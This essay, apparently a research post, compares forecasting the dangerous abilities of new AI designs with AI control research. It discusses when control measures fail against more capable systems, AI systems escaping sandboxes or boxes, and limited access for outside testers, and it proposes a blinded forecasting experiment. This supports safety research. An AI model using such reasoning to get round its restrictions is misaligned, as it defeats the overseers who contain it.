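Outsiders would have more to practise on if companies were more open. *total research transparency would be nice* argues that everyone should be able to see the same training code, architectures and scaling curves as any AI researcher, and to run the same experiments. The AI 2040 scenario includes a similar policy, under which companies publish their algorithms but keep their weights private. It predicts that this would discourage investment in new algorithms, and counts that as an advantage because it favours progress from extra computing power, which governments can track.

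Publishing a design helps people who want to build it as well as people who want to test it. Few people can use a design that needs a giant data centre, but if it runs on a gaming graphics card, publication could be the most dangerous step.

### Missing answers

When developers abandon a system because of a test, they rarely learn whether the test was right. Suppose testers flag 20 of 100 designs, and the developers abandon those 20. Of the 80 that go ahead, four turn out to be dangerous. If none of the abandoned designs was dangerous, the test missed every dangerous design. If all 20 were dangerous, it caught 20 out of 24. The developers would see the same record in both cases.

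They could learn more by choosing five of the 20 at random and continuing to develop them in a sealed environment. That would be expensive, and it might be reckless for the most worrying designs.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more fundamental objection that people can test their plans for superintelligence only in situations where failure isn't fatal, and get only one attempt where it is. Like Arvan's argument about sandboxes, this objection is stronger for a system's behaviour than for its abilities, because a system that can break into an exact copy of a power station's software can probably break into the original.

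Control researchers also lack answers to check their measures against. If a system never causes harm, they can't easily tell whether their measures stopped it or it never tried. So although missing answers make forecasting hard to improve, they don't explain why control would have had more attention.

### Secrecy and business

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of the priorities, warned that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The problem is acute with a new design, because a team can only show that it could become an excellent hacker by finding a way to train it to be one. Much the same method might turn it into an excellent programmer, so a safety team that succeeds has also done some of the developer's research.

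The team could publish its forecast, and later whether it came true, without publishing the method. Others could then judge how good its forecasts are. But rivals would learn where to look even from a bare statement that a strange new design will improve quickly with more computing power.

Secrecy may also make the field look more neglected than it is. Companies use small versions of a model to predict the performance of the full-size one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the same results would reveal a lot about danger. Arb Research's review is limited to public information, so it doesn't include work that companies keep private.

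Companies still have stronger reasons to test products than prototypes. Casper and Mindermann note that risk assessments can determine whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars, while a prototype has no customers or launch date. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the same website as *A Closer Look at Before and After*, notes that an AI with access to email and the web can earn its developer more money. Its description of training on internet-connected computers is out of date for OpenAI, which cut live internet access in 2026, but the financial incentive remains.

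Companies have more incentive to research control than forecasting. Good control measures let a company keep using a model it doesn't fully trust, whereas a forecast of danger mostly gives it a reason to stop. This is probably the best explanation for any imbalance between the two in companies' research.

This explanation works less well for government institutes and non-profits, which don't sell AI. But they depend on companies for access, and companies mostly offer them finished models for a short time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

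Companies have some reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its architecture. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. The paper proposes three levels of access, the fullest of which includes the model's internals, the ability to fine-tune it and comprehensive information about it. That level would suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. It would also suit a model with a new design, but the company would most want to keep that model's architecture secret.

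### Control needs a capability estimate

Control research can seem to avoid the forecasting problem altogether. Researchers assume that a system is trying to get around its restrictions, so they don't have to predict its goals. They can also start work right away with existing models.

But they still have to assume some limit on what the system can do, because no restrictions would hold against unlimited ability. Suppose that a company's measures stop 99% of harmful attempts by its current system and 80% of attempts by a more capable one. If each system makes ten independent attempts, the current one has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and the more capable one about an 89% chance. A company that mistook the second system for the first would greatly underestimate its risk.

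The AI 2040 plan depends on an estimate of this kind. One participant in the discussion, apparently one of the scenario's authors, expects control to work up to about the level of top human experts. If it doesn't, the participant said, developers would have to pause at whatever lower level control can handle. Another participant thought models had already passed the level control can handle, and that control would require going back to models from before the ones trained to reason at length. The two disagree about which abilities defeat control, and they can't settle this without measuring models' abilities.

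The plan's later stages also need an estimate. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a stopping point at which AI is just capable enough to automate AI research and continuing safety work. The definition includes what the system could do after further work to bring out its abilities, so testing its present ability wouldn't be enough to identify the stopping point.

Researchers may still have their priorities right. Control needs only an upper limit on ability, with some margin, and it may still prevent harm when a forecast is wrong. If forecasting new designs is as hard as it looks, an extra million dollars might well do more good in control than in forecasting.

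There is also a case for funding neither kind of research. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. That seems right for today's language models, which people understand fairly well, but the argument is weaker for a design for which nobody yet has a good method.

### Experiments that would help

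Casper and Mindermann want more reliable ways to bring out particular harmful abilities, and ways to infer that a system has rare or suppressed abilities that testers can't easily trigger. They also want practical thresholds for deciding when an ability is too risky for a given use. The AI Futures Project wants to know how much AI progress depends on large experiments. This work would help, but researchers could make progress on all of it without learning whether they can predict how an unfamiliar design will develop.

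A more direct experiment would have testers predict the abilities of a design whose later history is known but hidden from them. An organiser could collect 20 designs, including some that improved greatly with more computing power and some that stalled. The testers would get small versions of each and a fixed budget for experiments. They would then estimate the probability that a version trained with 1,000 times as much computation could do a task such as repairing faulty software. The organiser would compare their estimates with the known results.

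One way to score the testers' predictions is to take the squared difference between each probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and average it over all the designs, so that a lower score is better. If four of the 20 designs succeeded, a team that answered 20% every time would score 0.16 without examining any of them. A team that gave 70% to the four successes and 10% to the rest would score 0.026. Testers who couldn't score below 0.16 shouldn't advise anyone about a new design, because their predictions would be no more accurate than answering 20% every time.

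The hard part is keeping the history hidden. Any AI researcher who recognised a transformer would know how the design turned out, and so would any language model helping with the test. Companies could solve this by contributing designs that they tried but never published. Organisers could also revive old designs that their inventors dropped for lack of money and train larger versions, now that computing is cheaper. They would have to train them in a sealed environment, since nobody would know how they would turn out.

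If the experiment used well-known designs, it would reveal few new secrets. It would also give researchers practice and let them find out whether they had been right, which they can't do by shelving a system. Its main weakness is that the next dangerous design may have little in common with the last 20.

Organisers could learn more by giving different teams different evidence. One team might see only how loss fell as the small versions grew, while another also saw how quickly those versions learned an invented subject. If the second team's forecasts were consistently better, developers would have a good reason to add the learning test before giving a new design access to people or the internet.
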